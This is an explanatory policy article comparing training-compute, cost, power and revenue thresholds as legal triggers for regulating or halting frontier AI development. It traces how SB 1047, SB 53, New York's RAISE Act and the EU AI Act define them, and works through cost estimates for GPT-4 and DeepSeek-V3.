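# Training cost and data-center power as triggers for halting frontier AI development, compared with FLOP counts

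## What is an input trigger, and why look beyond counting operations?

Frontier AI development is the training of the most capable general-purpose AI models, which a few companies do on very large collections of specialized chips. Some proposals would restrict or stop this work once it reaches a certain point. Any such rule needs a trigger, which is an event that a regulator can recognize and that makes the obligation take effect. Legislators have mostly chosen the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Triggers could also be based on the cost of a training run or the electric power that a data center can draw. California's vetoed SB 1047 had a $100 million cost threshold alongside its operation count, according to a California State Assembly analysis, and a later bill sets its threshold at 20 megawatts.

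An input trigger is a rule that takes effect when an input to AI development, such as training operations, money or power, passes a set amount. The obvious alternative is a trigger based on the output, such as a model's skill at cyberattacks. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) compared thresholds based on training operations with thresholds based on model capabilities. They judged that capabilities are the better guide to risk, but that operations are far easier to measure and forecast early in development.

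If a halt is meant to stop anyone from building a certain kind of model, a test that needs the finished model comes too late, because by then the model exists and someone can copy or steal it. A developer can test a partly trained version, but then somebody has to guess what the remaining training will add. Inputs come earlier, since the developer has to budget for the run, secure the chips and find the electricity before training starts.

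### From money to capability

A developer buys or rents chips, which use electricity to perform operations. During training, these operations adjust the model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds, and this gives the model its capabilities. Input triggers measure what goes into this process, not the capabilities that result. A cost trigger measures spending, a power trigger measures the electrical capacity supplying the chips, and an operation count measures the computation itself.

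The link between spending and capability depends on the price of chips, the power they need, the operations they perform in an hour, and how skillfully engineers turn operations into capability, all of which can change. Power is therefore a less direct measure of capability than an operation count, and cost is less direct still. But cost and power might be easier for outsiders to observe. An operation leaves no trace outside the computer, whereas a chip purchase has a seller and a large data center needs a grid connection or its own generators.

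Even the operation count measures risk only indirectly. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, the fullest defense of counting operations, Heim and Koessler (2024) described the link as a series of correlations. More training operations go with lower loss (a measure of a model's prediction errors), lower loss with greater capability, and greater capability with greater risk. None of these correlations is perfect. Some abilities seem to appear suddenly, and performance on a few tasks has worsened with scale before improving. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself. Heim and Koessler concluded that the count is only a "very crude proxy" for risk. Thresholds set in dollars or megawatts have the same weakness and add further steps, because cost or power must first be converted into operations.

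### The units, with one worked example

A FLOP is one arithmetic operation, such as an addition or a multiplication, on floating-point numbers, the format in which computers handle very large, very small and fractional values. FLOP/s is the number of these operations a chip performs per second. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, and a FLOP threshold is a legal cutoff set on that total. In an example from Heim and Koessler, an Nvidia A100 chip running for a week at its peak rate of 312 trillion FLOP/s performs 1.9×10^20 FLOP.

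Chips run below their peak rate because they spend part of the time waiting for data. Utilization is the share of the peak rate that a training run achieves. A chip-hour is one chip running for one hour, and it is the usual unit for renting chips.

Power, measured in watts, is also a rate. Energy is power multiplied by time, so a site that draws 10 megawatts for an hour consumes 10 megawatt-hours. IT power is what the computing equipment draws, and facility power is what the whole site draws, including cooling. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is facility power divided by IT power, so a site with a PUE of 1.25 draws 25% more power than its computing equipment.

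Suppose a developer runs 10,000 A100s for 90 days at 40% utilization and pays $1.50 per chip-hour. Each chip draws 0.8 kilowatts, including its share of servers and networking, and the site has a PUE of 1.25. These figures, except the chip's peak rate, are round numbers for illustration.

| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 10,000 chips × 2,160 hours | 21.6 million |
| Rental bill | 21.6 million × $1.50 | $32.4 million |
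| IT power | 10,000 × 0.8 kW | 8 MW |
| Facility power | 8 MW × 1.25 | 10 MW |
| Energy | 10 MW × 2,160 hours | 21,600 MWh |
| Training compute | 10,000 × 312 trillion FLOP/s × 0.40 × 7.78 million seconds | 9.7×10^24 FLOP |

This run ends just short of the European Union's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the engineers raise utilization from 40% to 42%, it finishes above the threshold with the same chips, the same cost and nearly the same power draw. Three more days of training would also take it over the threshold, adding about 3% to the cost without changing the power draw. Over a full year, the same 10-megawatt site could perform 3.9×10^25 FLOP of training, or it could do no training and only answer customers' questions.

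A power threshold therefore measures a site's capacity rather than the computing it has done. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a similar threshold by requiring reports on computing clusters that could perform more than a certain number of operations per second. As Heim and Koessler noted, such a threshold concerns possession of hardware, which can run finished models as well as train new ones.

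### The FLOP thresholds in law

The EU AI Act has the lowest general threshold. Under the European Commission's *Article 51* page, regulators presume that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses systemic risk, if it was trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations. The model's provider must notify the Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The presumption is rebuttable, so a provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold.

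California's SB 53, which became law in September 2025, sets a threshold ten times higher. According to the text in AGORA's online archive of AI legislation (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the law defines a frontier model as a foundation model (one with broad training data and many possible uses) whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Developers of such models must publish a transparency report when they deploy one and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks.

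New York copied the definition in its RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed the final version in March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. Illinois has enacted a law with the same 10^26 threshold and effective date, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). A pending federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, also uses 10^26, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

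A developer that crosses any of these thresholds takes on duties but can keep training. The closest provision to a halt is in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, which bars a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. The statement covers ownership and contact details. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day, plus any assessments owed.

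### What training compute has going for it

Heim and Koessler credited training compute with six features:

- It tracks risk, through the chain of loss and capability.
- It is easy to measure, because a developer can calculate it from the model's specifications or from records of hardware use.
- It is hard to circumvent, because with a given architecture and algorithm less compute means a less capable model.
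- The developer can know it before deployment and estimate it before training.
- Outsiders such as cloud companies can verify it without seeing the model's design or data.
- It tracks cost, so a high line spares small firms and universities.

They estimated that a 10^25 FLOP training run would cost about $7 million and a 10^26 FLOP run about $70 million. Those figures assume that an Nvidia H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, which they called rather optimistic. They cover only the final large run, not staff or earlier experiments.

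The six features reduce to three tests that apply equally well to dollars and megawatts. *Observability* covers ease of measurement, advance knowledge and outside verification, which all concern who can learn the number and when. *Drift* is change over time in the training that a fixed threshold permits. It covers tracking risk and tracking cost, because both depend on exchange rates that move. *Gaming* is how easily a developer can stay under the threshold and still build much the same model, and it covers resistance to circumvention.

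California's legislature set out similar criteria in SB 53, which requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend each year from 2027 whether the law's definitions need updating. In AGORA's copy of the text, the department must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will cover it, how complex that determination is, and whether other parties can verify it.

Heim and Koessler defended compute as an "initial filter", an inexpensive way to decide which models deserve a closer look. They argued that cruder proxies should trigger less burdensome and less definitive requirements, and that stricter requirements should have higher thresholds. They did allow more weight to a compute threshold high enough to affect only a few well-resourced companies, but their example was customer checks by large cloud providers, a much milder duty than stopping development. A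 halt is among the most burdensome and definitive requirements, so basing one on an input alone goes beyond what they recommend, whether that input is measured in operations, dollars or megawatts.

### The complaints against counting operations

Critics of compute thresholds most often point to algorithmic progress. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same capability, so increasingly capable models fall under a fixed threshold. Sara Hooker warned in a 2024 critique that compute thresholds may quickly become obsolete. Answering her, Heim and Koessler argued that the change is gradual, that it is natural progress rather than evasion, and that regulators can update the number. Their reply is fair for a reporting duty but weaker for a halt, because it hardly matters whether a dangerous model fell under the threshold through evasion or ordinary research.

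But algorithmic progress is a poor reason to switch from operation counts to cost or power, because it makes all three less reliable measures of capability. A method that halves the operations needed to train a model also halves the chip-hours, and therefore the rental bill and the energy used.

The number of models above the threshold is also expected to rise. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models now exceed 10^26 operations, while analysts project about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. On those projections, a halt fixed at 10^26 would stop a few leading projects today but a large part of the industry in 2030. Heim and Koessler note that better methods are a reason to lower a threshold, while cheaper computing is a reason to raise it, because it brings smaller developers into scope.

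After the main training run, developers refine a model with fine-tuning (further training on selected data) and reinforcement learning (training by reward). Heim and Koessler wanted regulators to count only the main run, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much compute. But they also cited estimates that post-training enhancements can improve a model as much as a 5-fold to 20-fold increase in training compute would. A model with a main run of 9×10^25 FLOP would stay under the 10^26 threshold after a 1% addition, but a 5-fold gain would make it perform like an unrefined model trained with 4.5×10^26 FLOP. They proposed setting the threshold with the refined system in mind and, if necessary, leaving a safety margin of about a factor of ten. California and New York count fine-tuning and reinforcement learning toward the total, which is safer now that developers train reasoning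 models with long runs of reinforcement learning.

Even the broadest count of training operations excludes the operations a model performs after training, known as inference compute. Many current models give better answers when they compute for longer on each question, so a developer can increase a model's capability without raising its training total. A threshold on data-center power covers the machines that do this work, but it cannot distinguish them from machines serving routine requests.

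The strongest reason to consider cost and power is that developers count and report their own training operations. Heim and Koessler found no standardized method for counting them, and thought the details unimportant because training compute was growing about fourfold a year and would soon carry any leading model well past the threshold. That reasoning holds for a notification duty, but under a halt, a developer at 9.5×10^25 operations would have every reason to argue about which operations count. The outside check Heim and Koessler had in mind relies on cloud companies, so it would not cover a developer that owns its data centers. They reported that, as of July 2024, Inflection-2 was the only model available in the EU with an official report of more than 10^25 operations, while GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra had only estimates.

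### Cost and energy in Annex XIII

European law already allows for other inputs. Besides the automatic presumption at 10^25, the Commission can designate individual models as posing systemic risk, which the European Commission's *Recital 111* describes as a complement to the threshold. Annex XIII lists seven criteria for that decision. In the text that the Council of the European Union (2024) adopted, criterion (c) is the amount of computation used for training. The Commission can count the operations directly or use an amount "indicated by a combination of other variables", such as the estimated cost, duration and energy consumption of training.

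The annex gives only limited support for triggers based on cost or power. It lists cost, time and energy only as evidence about computation, and sets no amount for any of them. It also refers to a combination of these variables, so a cost estimate alone would fit the wording poorly. Energy is a total for the whole training run, whereas a data-center rule would be based on power.

Annex XI of the same Act, which lists the technical documents that providers must keep, makes energy even less useful as a trigger. Providers must record a model's known or estimated energy consumption, but if they do not know it, they may base the figure on the computational resources used. That figure is then the developer's own operation count converted to different units, so it cannot be used to check the count. The Commission would need a meter at the site or the electricity supplier's records to get an independent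 figure.

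## Where did the hundred-million-dollar line come from, and what became of it?

The $100 million line was a concession to startups. State senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The version senators considered that spring had no dollar figure in its definition of a "covered model", a model whose developer takes on the bill's safety duties. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, gives two ways for a model to qualify. Either its training took more than 10^26 operations, or its developer could reasonably expect it to perform about as well on common benchmarks (standard tests of ability) as a model trained with that many operations.

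Wiener argued for 10^26 because the largest models so far had probably used about 10^25 operations. Testers had found no hazardous capabilities in them but had seen warning signs, so he thought it prudent to require testing from the next order of magnitude up. The number also matched the threshold in President Biden's executive order.

The performance test was meant to account for algorithmic progress. It compared a new model with what 10^26 operations could achieve "in 2024", so the bill would have covered smaller training runs as methods improved. If methods became three times more efficient each year, a 2025 model would meet the 2024 standard with 3.3×10^25 operations, and a 2026 model with 1.1×10^25. This depended on keeping the words "in 2024", which the committee noted Wiener had agreed to remove. Without a fixed year, the test would compare each model with a 10^26 model of the same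 date, and would cover only developers who were unusually efficient for their time.

An industry coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce objected to both tests. It told the committee that the thresholds would be obsolete within a year, and that small malicious models could be more dangerous than large responsible ones. The committee also asked who would decide which benchmarks count.

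This early version came closer to requiring a halt than any later one. It barred a developer that could not rule out hazardous capabilities from training a covered model while there was an unreasonable risk of someone using it to cause critical harm, such as mass casualties. The bill that passed dropped this ban. It required developers to have safeguards in place before training, including the ability to shut the training down, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk.

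### From OR to AND

Wiener announced the dollar line at a town hall, according to Transformer's *Wiener: SB 1047 is 'not looking to cover startups'*. A model would now be covered only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost at least $100 million. Ari Kagan of Economic Security Project Action, one of the bill's sponsors, said the definition should cover only the very few companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Wiener also said he had turned down proposals to require a license for training models above a certain size. The cost line was part of his effort to keep the bill "light touch".

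In July, Wiener (2024) repeated in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z* that he had added the requirement to avoid covering startups by accident. He does not explain in the letter why he chose $100 million, but it was close to the cost of a run of 10^26 operations at the time. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi) cited rough estimates from Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that such a run would cost $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100 chips.

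Mowshowitz supported the bill but thought the change badly weakened its definition. "Effectively, the 10^26 requirement is dead," he wrote. By his account, the old bill would have grown stricter over time because the test that Wiener dropped kept 2024 as its reference year, while the new one would grow weaker because $100 million buys more operations as computing gets cheaper. He conceded that the practical loss might be small, since the largest models would soon cost far more than $100 million and the old bill had already exempted models that were clearly behind the frontier.

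That concession makes sense for a bill about safety testing, where the priority is testing the leading models. The concession would matter much more under a halt, because a developer could lawfully keep training models just below a line that rises every year.

### The definition that passed

The California Legislature passed *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) at the end of August 2024. Under the bill, a newly trained model counted as covered if training it took more than 10^26 operations and that computing cost more than $100 million. The developer had to assess the cost reasonably, using the "average market prices of cloud compute at the start of training".

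The $100 million figure was therefore the calculated cost of renting the computing power, even for a developer that owned its chips. Wiener's letter had described it more loosely as money that a developer "must spend". The June text had used prices "at the time of training", which is ambiguous for a run that lasts months, so committee amendments specified prices at the start of training. This let a developer work out in advance how many operations it could perform before the duties applied. At $70 million per 10^26 operations, it would reach $100 million after about 1.4×10^26 operations.

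Fine-tuned models had their own line, which changed more often than the main one.

| Version | Newly trained models | Fine-tuned models |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Over 10^26 operations, or similar performance | No numerical line |
| Early June 2024 | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | A separate model once fine-tuning exceeds 25% of the original's training operations |
| Committee amendments, June 2024 | The same, but an agency can change the operation count from 2027 | At least 3×10^25 operations |
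| Passed in August 2024 | The same | At least 3×10^25 operations and over $10 million |

These lines decided who was responsible for a modified model. Whoever fine-tuned a model above the line became the developer of a new covered model, while below it the original developer remained responsible for the copy as a "derivative" of its own model. In *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection doubted that an original developer could guarantee the safety of a model after so much extra training. OpenAI reported that fine-tuning begins to change a model's behavior after 50 to 100 examples, or about 200,000 tokens (word fragments). Leaked specifications suggested that it had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens, about 65 million times as many.

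The $10 million figure may also have created a gap. The final text counts a fine-tuned copy as a derivative if the fine-tuning used no more than 3×10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million. Read literally, this excludes every copy that cost less than $10 million to fine-tune, which would be nearly all of them. Legislators almost certainly did not intend this, and a court might have read the clause differently.

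The June version also used cost to set fines. The state could seek up to 10% of a model's development cost, excluding labor, for a first violation and up to 30% for later ones. A developer therefore had two reasons to assess its costs low, since a low figure could exempt the model from the bill and would reduce the fine if the bill did cover the model. Using market prices limited this somewhat, because a developer could not simply report the figure in its own accounts.

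The bill also gave cloud companies a role in monitoring the threshold. Anyone operating a computing cluster capable of at least 10^20 operations per second had to have procedures for customers who used enough computing to train a covered model, including an assessment of whether they intended to train one. At its peak rate, such a cluster performs 10^26 operations in under 12 days. A cloud company knows how much computing it sold and at what price, so it is well placed to check a customer's figure, but this check also misses developers that own their clusters.

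### Why the agency could raise the line but not lower it

From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency was to update the operation count every year by regulation, with the approval of a new Board of Frontier Models. If it issued no regulation, 10^26 would stay in force. The agency could not change the $100 million figure, which would only be adjusted for inflation each year from January 2026, using California's consumer price index. At 3% inflation, it would reach about $116 million after five years. The index measures household costs such as rent and food, so the adjustment would have raised the dollar threshold even while computing became cheaper.

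The Assembly committee gave two reasons for letting the agency change the operation threshold. It would need to be lowered if models trained with 10^25 operations became able to cause critical harm. It could be raised, to avoid overwhelming the regulator, if models trained with 10^26 operations proved harmless.

Only the upward change would reliably have worked. Let T be the agency's operation count, p the market price of one operation, and C the number of operations used to train a model. The model is covered if C is greater than T and p × C is greater than $100 million. Both are true only when C is greater than the larger of T and $100 million ÷ p. Here is the effective line at Clark's two prices:

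| Operation count set by the agency | Effective line if 10^26 operations cost $110 million | Effective line if they cost $70 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10^25 | 9.1×10^25 | 1.4×10^26 |
| 10^26 | 10^26 | 1.4×10^26 |
| 10^27 | 10^27 | 10^27 |

At the lower price, cutting the count from 10^26 to 10^25 would have made the definition a pure cost test without bringing in any more models. A run of 10^25 operations cost about $7 million, a fourteenth of the required amount, so the agency still could not have reached the models the committee was worried about. At the higher price, the agency could have lowered the effective line by only 9%.

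The committee noted that if 10^26 operations came to cost less than $100 million, and such models proved broadly capable of critical harm, the legislature might have to change the dollar figure. But in the same analysis, it reassured critics that the cost threshold "cannot be altered except by future legislative action". In his July letter, Wiener presented the adjustable operation count as a way for the bill to adapt to new science, without mentioning that the dollar threshold limited this flexibility.

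The agency had a little more room to lower the threshold for fine-tuned models. At $70 million per 10^26 operations, $10 million pays for about 1.4×10^25, so the agency could have cut the fine-tuning threshold of 3×10^25 roughly in half before the cost test became the stricter of the two.

### Did the dollar line satisfy the startups?

The amendments mostly failed to win over opponents of the California bill. The startup investor Y Combinator wrote an open letter against it, signed by more than 140 technology companies, according to ITPro's *Lawmakers and startups lock horns over California AI legislation*. The signatories appreciated the amendments so far but still thought the bill could harm competition. In August OpenAI also opposed the bill, arguing that regulation should be left to the federal government and that companies would leave California (Fortune, 2024).

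Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm with investments in nearly 100 AI developers, made the most detailed attack on the $100 million threshold itself. *Senate Bill 1047* (2024), the firm's reply to Wiener's letter, called the threshold "largely meaningless". It claimed that even early-stage startups routinely exceeded it, and pointed out that many had raised well over $100 million to pay for training.

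This evidence does not support the claim. The definition concerned the computing cost of one model, whereas a funding round has to pay for several models, failed experiments, salaries and other expenses. The model also had to exceed 10^26 operations, and the Assembly committee estimated that the most advanced models of the time used about a tenth of that. Andreessen Horowitz counted at least three existing models above 3×10^25 operations and warned that the number would soon triple. But 3×10^25 was the threshold for fine-tuning a model that was already covered, and the firm compared it with the operations used to train models from scratch.

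The firm's complaint about fine-tuning was better founded. When it sent its letter on August 2, the fine-tuning threshold had no cost condition, so Wiener was wrong to say that the bill applied only to models costing over $100 million. The final text added the $10 million condition.

Andreessen Horowitz also feared that the agency would use its discretion to cover more and more startups. The arithmetic above rules this out for newly trained models, because no regulation could have covered a model that cost less than $100 million to train.

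### The veto

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) wrote that the central question was whether to base regulation on the cost and number of computations needed to develop a model, or on the system's actual risks. He argued that a bill aimed only at "the most expensive and large-scale models" could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller, specialized models might be equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system was used in high-risk settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it applied strict standards to even the basic functions of a large system.

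The first of these arguments applies to input triggers in general. A developer can build a narrow model for designing pathogens with few operations, little money and little power, and none of the three measures would catch it. But the veto message names no such model and proposes no other measure that a regulator could apply before training. It calls for rules based on evidence about AI systems and their capabilities, which is mostly available only after a model exists.

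In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, Mowshowitz focused on the alternative of regulating how people use AI. He argued that if developers can build dangerous systems unsafely, later restrictions on use can't be enforced against users or the systems themselves. This is a good answer to Newsom's complaint about settings and uses, but it doesn't address the point about small models, which SB 1047 did not cover.

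The dollar line had made the bill more vulnerable to that objection. The original performance test would have covered a model that matched the 2024 frontier with fewer operations, but Wiener dropped it to reassure startups, which left the bill covering only expensive models. Even the original test relied on general benchmarks and could have missed a specialized model of the kind Newsom described.

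### New York adopts the line and repeals it

New York's legislators took up the compute-cost line the following year in the RAISE Act. An early version, published by the New York State Senate, defined compute cost much as California had, by "average published market prices of cloud compute in the United States" when training starts. The word "published" is a small improvement because regulators can use price lists that anyone can look up.

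The bill that passed in June 2025, as published by the New York State Senate, defined a frontier model as either one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or one made from such a model by knowledge distillation at a compute cost above $5 million. Distillation means training a smaller model on a larger model or its outputs so that the smaller one has similar capabilities. SB 1047's definitions did not mention distillation.

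The distillation line had no operation count of its own, so once the original model qualified, whether the distilled one did depended only on cost. At $70 million per 10^26 operations, $5 million pays for about 7×10^24, which is less than a tenth of the general threshold. This was a reasonable response to capable small models, since distillation is a known way of making them.

In practice, the line would have applied to few companies. According to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, the duties applied only to "large developers", which also had to have spent more than $100 million in total on computing to train frontier models. The extra condition made no difference to a company with its own $100 million model. But a company that only distilled other companies' models, at $6 million each, would have had to make 17 of them before the duties applied.

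Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on December 19, 2025, with changes agreed but not yet enacted, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models*. The signed text still had the compute-cost lines. The National Law Review reported that Hochul had secured the legislature's agreement to replace them with a revenue threshold, so that New York and California would share "a unified benchmark". Lawmakers introduced the amending bill in January 2026, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The bill repealed and replaced the whole article of law, and Hochul signed it in March.

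New York dropped its cost lines before the act took effect, and Hochul's aim was to match California, so the repeal is not evidence that cost lines fail in practice. SB 1047 was vetoed, so neither state ever required a developer to calculate a compute cost for a regulator. As a result, there is no record of how developers would have calculated it or how often officials would have disputed their figures.

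### Revenue in place of cost

California had made its own switch to revenue while drafting SB 53. In July 2025 an Assembly committee added a condition of $100 million in annual revenue to the bill's definition of a large developer, which had relied on computing alone. According to the California State Assembly analysis, the condition was meant to avoid overburdening smaller startups. Wiener had given the same reason for the cost line in SB 1047, which was also $100 million. By the time SB 53 became law in September, the revenue figure was $500 million.

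New York's new text has the same structure, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The basic reporting duties apply to any developer above 10^26 operations, whatever the training cost. The heavier duties apply only if the developer and its affiliates had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year. These duties include the safety framework, the disclosure statement, and a quarterly summary to the state of the developer's assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use.

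After this change, fewer companies face the heavier duties, but the lighter duties now cover models that the cost threshold would have excluded. At $70 million per 10^26 operations, a model trained with 1.2×10^26 operations would have cost $84 million and fallen outside the 2025 text, but the 2026 text requires its developer to report. The change also removed the separate threshold for distilled models, so a model distilled with 10^25 operations no longer qualifies through its cost.

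Revenue is much easier to observe than compute cost. Companies already record it for tax authorities and investors, accounting rules define it, and auditors check it. Calculating compute cost requires choosing a cloud price and deciding which experiments belong to which model. Because the law uses revenue from the previous calendar year, a developer knows on January 1 whether it is above the line.

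Revenue is also hard to split up, because affiliates' revenues count toward the total. The New York State Senate's text defines an affiliate as a person "controlling, controlled by, or under common control with" another. A parent's revenue therefore counts toward its subsidiary's total, so a rich company cannot get under the threshold by moving its training into a new subsidiary that sells nothing. The revenue of an outside investor without control does not count, however much it invests.

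The main weakness of revenue as a measure is that a company can train a very large model before selling anything. Suppose investors give a new laboratory $1 billion to spend on rented computing. At $70 million per 10^26 operations, this pays for about 1.4×10^27 operations, 14 times the legal threshold. A line based on training cost would apply to the laboratory on its first large run. Without revenue, however, it would have only the lighter duties in New York, and the ban on developing models without a disclosure statement would not apply to it. If it began selling in 2027 and took in $600 million that year, the heavier duties would start in 2028, possibly long after it had trained the model.

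Exempting small companies by revenue may be reasonable in transparency laws, since they avoid some paperwork and still have to report serious incidents. It would work poorly in a halt. A training run doesn't change a company's revenue while it is under way, so revenue can't be used to decide when to stop. It could only determine who is exempt, and exempting developers with less than $500 million in sales would let a well-funded laboratory keep training after its larger competitors had stopped.

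## What counts as the cost of training a model, and who can check it?

No state ever enforced a training-cost threshold, so researchers working from public information have done most of the work of calculating such costs. Their estimates for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, range from $40 million to $800 million. The researchers broadly agree on how OpenAI trained the model, but their estimates differ because "cost" can mean the value the chips lost during training, the rent for the chips, their purchase price, or the total spent on developing the model.

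Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) set out a method for each meaning of cost in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*. They worked at Stanford University and Epoch AI, a research organization that collects data on AI development. Their main analysis covers 41 models released between October 2015 and the end of 2023, each among the ten largest by training compute when it came out.

### Four definitions

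Cloud-price cost, the definition SB 1047 used, is what it would cost to rent the computing. Acquisition cost is the up-front price of all the hardware. Amortized cost is the part of the hardware's value that the training run uses up, plus electricity. Full development cost adds experiments, failed attempts, evaluation and staff.

The table applies each definition to GPT-4 and to the example from the first section, in which 10,000 A100 chips run for 90 days.

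| Definition | Formula | Example run | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amortized cost | Value per chip when training starts × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32, plus energy | $16 million | $40 million |
| Cloud-price cost | Chip-hours × rental price per chip-hour | $32 million | $78 million |
| Full development cost | Amortized cost × a factor for experiments and failures, plus staff | $48 million | About $140–190 million |
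| Acquisition cost | Number of chips × purchase price per chip, including servers and networking | $250 million | $800 million |

The amortized formula needs some explanation. A year has 8,760 hours, so dividing chip-hours by 8,760 gives chip-years. The 0.32 is the yearly rate at which a chip loses value because newer chips offer more computing per dollar. Cottier and colleagues put that improvement at 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, which leaves a year-old chip worth about 72% of its purchase price. (The loss over a full year is therefore 28%, but the rate is 32% at the start, and the formula applies the starting rate to the whole run.)

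Suppose the developer in the example bought its chips a year before training for $25,000 each, including servers and networking. They are now worth about $18,000 each. The run uses 2,466 chip-years, so the hardware loses about $14 million in value. Electricity at $80 per megawatt-hour adds $1.7 million, for a total of $16 million. If experiments double that amount and staff make up a third of the full cost, development costs $48 million. These prices are again round numbers for illustration.

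The cost of energy equals chip-hours × the chip's rated power × the average share of that power it draws × PUE × the price of electricity. For the four models that Cottier and colleagues costed in full (GPT-3, OPT-175B, GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra), energy made up only 2–6% of the total, compared with 47–64% for hardware and 29–49% for staff.

### GPT-4 and a $100 million line

GPT-4's cost is below $100 million under two of the definitions and above it under the other two. Stanford University's 2024 AI Index put the cloud-price figure at over $78 million, according to the data-graphics site Voronoi. Cottier and colleagues estimated the amortized cost and the acquisition cost. They also estimated an amortized cost of $90 million for the hardware used in GPT-4's whole development, including experiments. If hardware made up 47–64% of the total, as it did for the four models they analyzed, the full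 cost was roughly $140–190 million.

On average, estimates based on cloud prices were about twice as high as amortized estimates. Large developers usually own their chips or rent them under private agreements, and pay less than the public price. Both methods produced similar growth rates, so either is good enough for studying trends. But Cottier and colleagues warned that public rental prices are less reliable for estimating the cost of an individual model, and a legal threshold has to be applied to individual models. SB 1047 would have avoided this problem by using market prices to make cost a standardized measure of computing, expressed in dollars.

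The acquisition cost is the price of the cluster, regardless of how long the training run lasts. If OpenAI had used the same hardware for only ten days, the figure would still have been $800 million. Like a power threshold, a $100 million threshold on acquisition cost would cover any model trained on the full cluster, however briefly.

Amortized cost comes closest to what a run costs its developer, but it depends on accounting choices. If the developer in the example wrote off its chips evenly over five years, the hardware charge would be $12 million, compared with $21 million over three years. Amortized cost is also harder to calculate for Google, which trains on chips of its own design, called TPUs. These had no purchase price, so Cottier and colleagues had to estimate what they cost to produce.

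Full development cost is the hardest to measure. Staff pay includes shares in the company, and excluding them lowers staff pay to roughly a fifth to a third of the total. Even this definition omits the cost of the data-center building and of acquiring training data.

### What DeepSeek's $5.576 million covers

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a training cost of $5.576 million in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*. The figure is based on cloud prices for Nvidia H800 chips, which have the same peak speed as H100s but slower memory and connections.

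| Stage | H800 chip-hours | Cost at $2 per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training (the main run) | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Context extension (training on longer texts) | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.01 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

The $2 is an assumed rental price. DeepSeek describes the 2,048 chips as its own cluster, so the total is a calculation and may not match what the company spent. DeepSeek also states that the total covers only the "official training" and leaves out earlier research and ablation experiments (trials that change one component to measure its effect). The formula also excludes staff and the price of buying the chips. Assuming $30,000 per chip, including servers and networking, the cluster would have cost about $61 million, eleven times the published figure.

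The $5.576 million figure may also leave out much of the cost of V3's reasoning skills. During post-training, DeepSeek distilled these skills into V3 from one of its R1 models. Post-training accounts for less than 0.2% of the chip-hours, and the table has no line for training the R1 model.

Readers have often ignored these limits. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic disciplines, compares DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million with estimates of $50–100 million for GPT-4 and calls DeepSeek-V3 significantly more cost-efficient. The size of the gap depends on how cost is defined. GPT-4 cost 14 times as much at cloud prices. Comparing its amortized cost with DeepSeek-V3's cloud-price cost gives a ratio of only 7, but it would be a mistake to mix the two measures. The two models also came out 21 months apart.

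The comparison in *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) is better because it uses chip-hours. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, also from 2024, took 30.84 million hours on H100s, about 11 times as many as DeepSeek-V3 took on its weaker chips. At DeepSeek's price of $2 per chip-hour, Llama's training would cost $62 million. The paper adds that some people doubt DeepSeek's figures.

In an example from *DeepResearchEval* (2026), an automated fact-checker wrongly dismissed the $5.6 million figure as a community estimate that DeepSeek had not reported. The company gives the figure in the introduction to its report.

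### Where does training begin and end?

Including post-training barely changed the total for DeepSeek-V3, but it made a large difference for Grok 4, which xAI launched in July 2025. TBPN Digest's news summary *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier* (2025) reports that xAI spent as much on reinforcement learning as on pre-training. If so, a rule that counted only pre-training would record half the cost. It would let through a $160 million model with the same split, because only $80 million would count.

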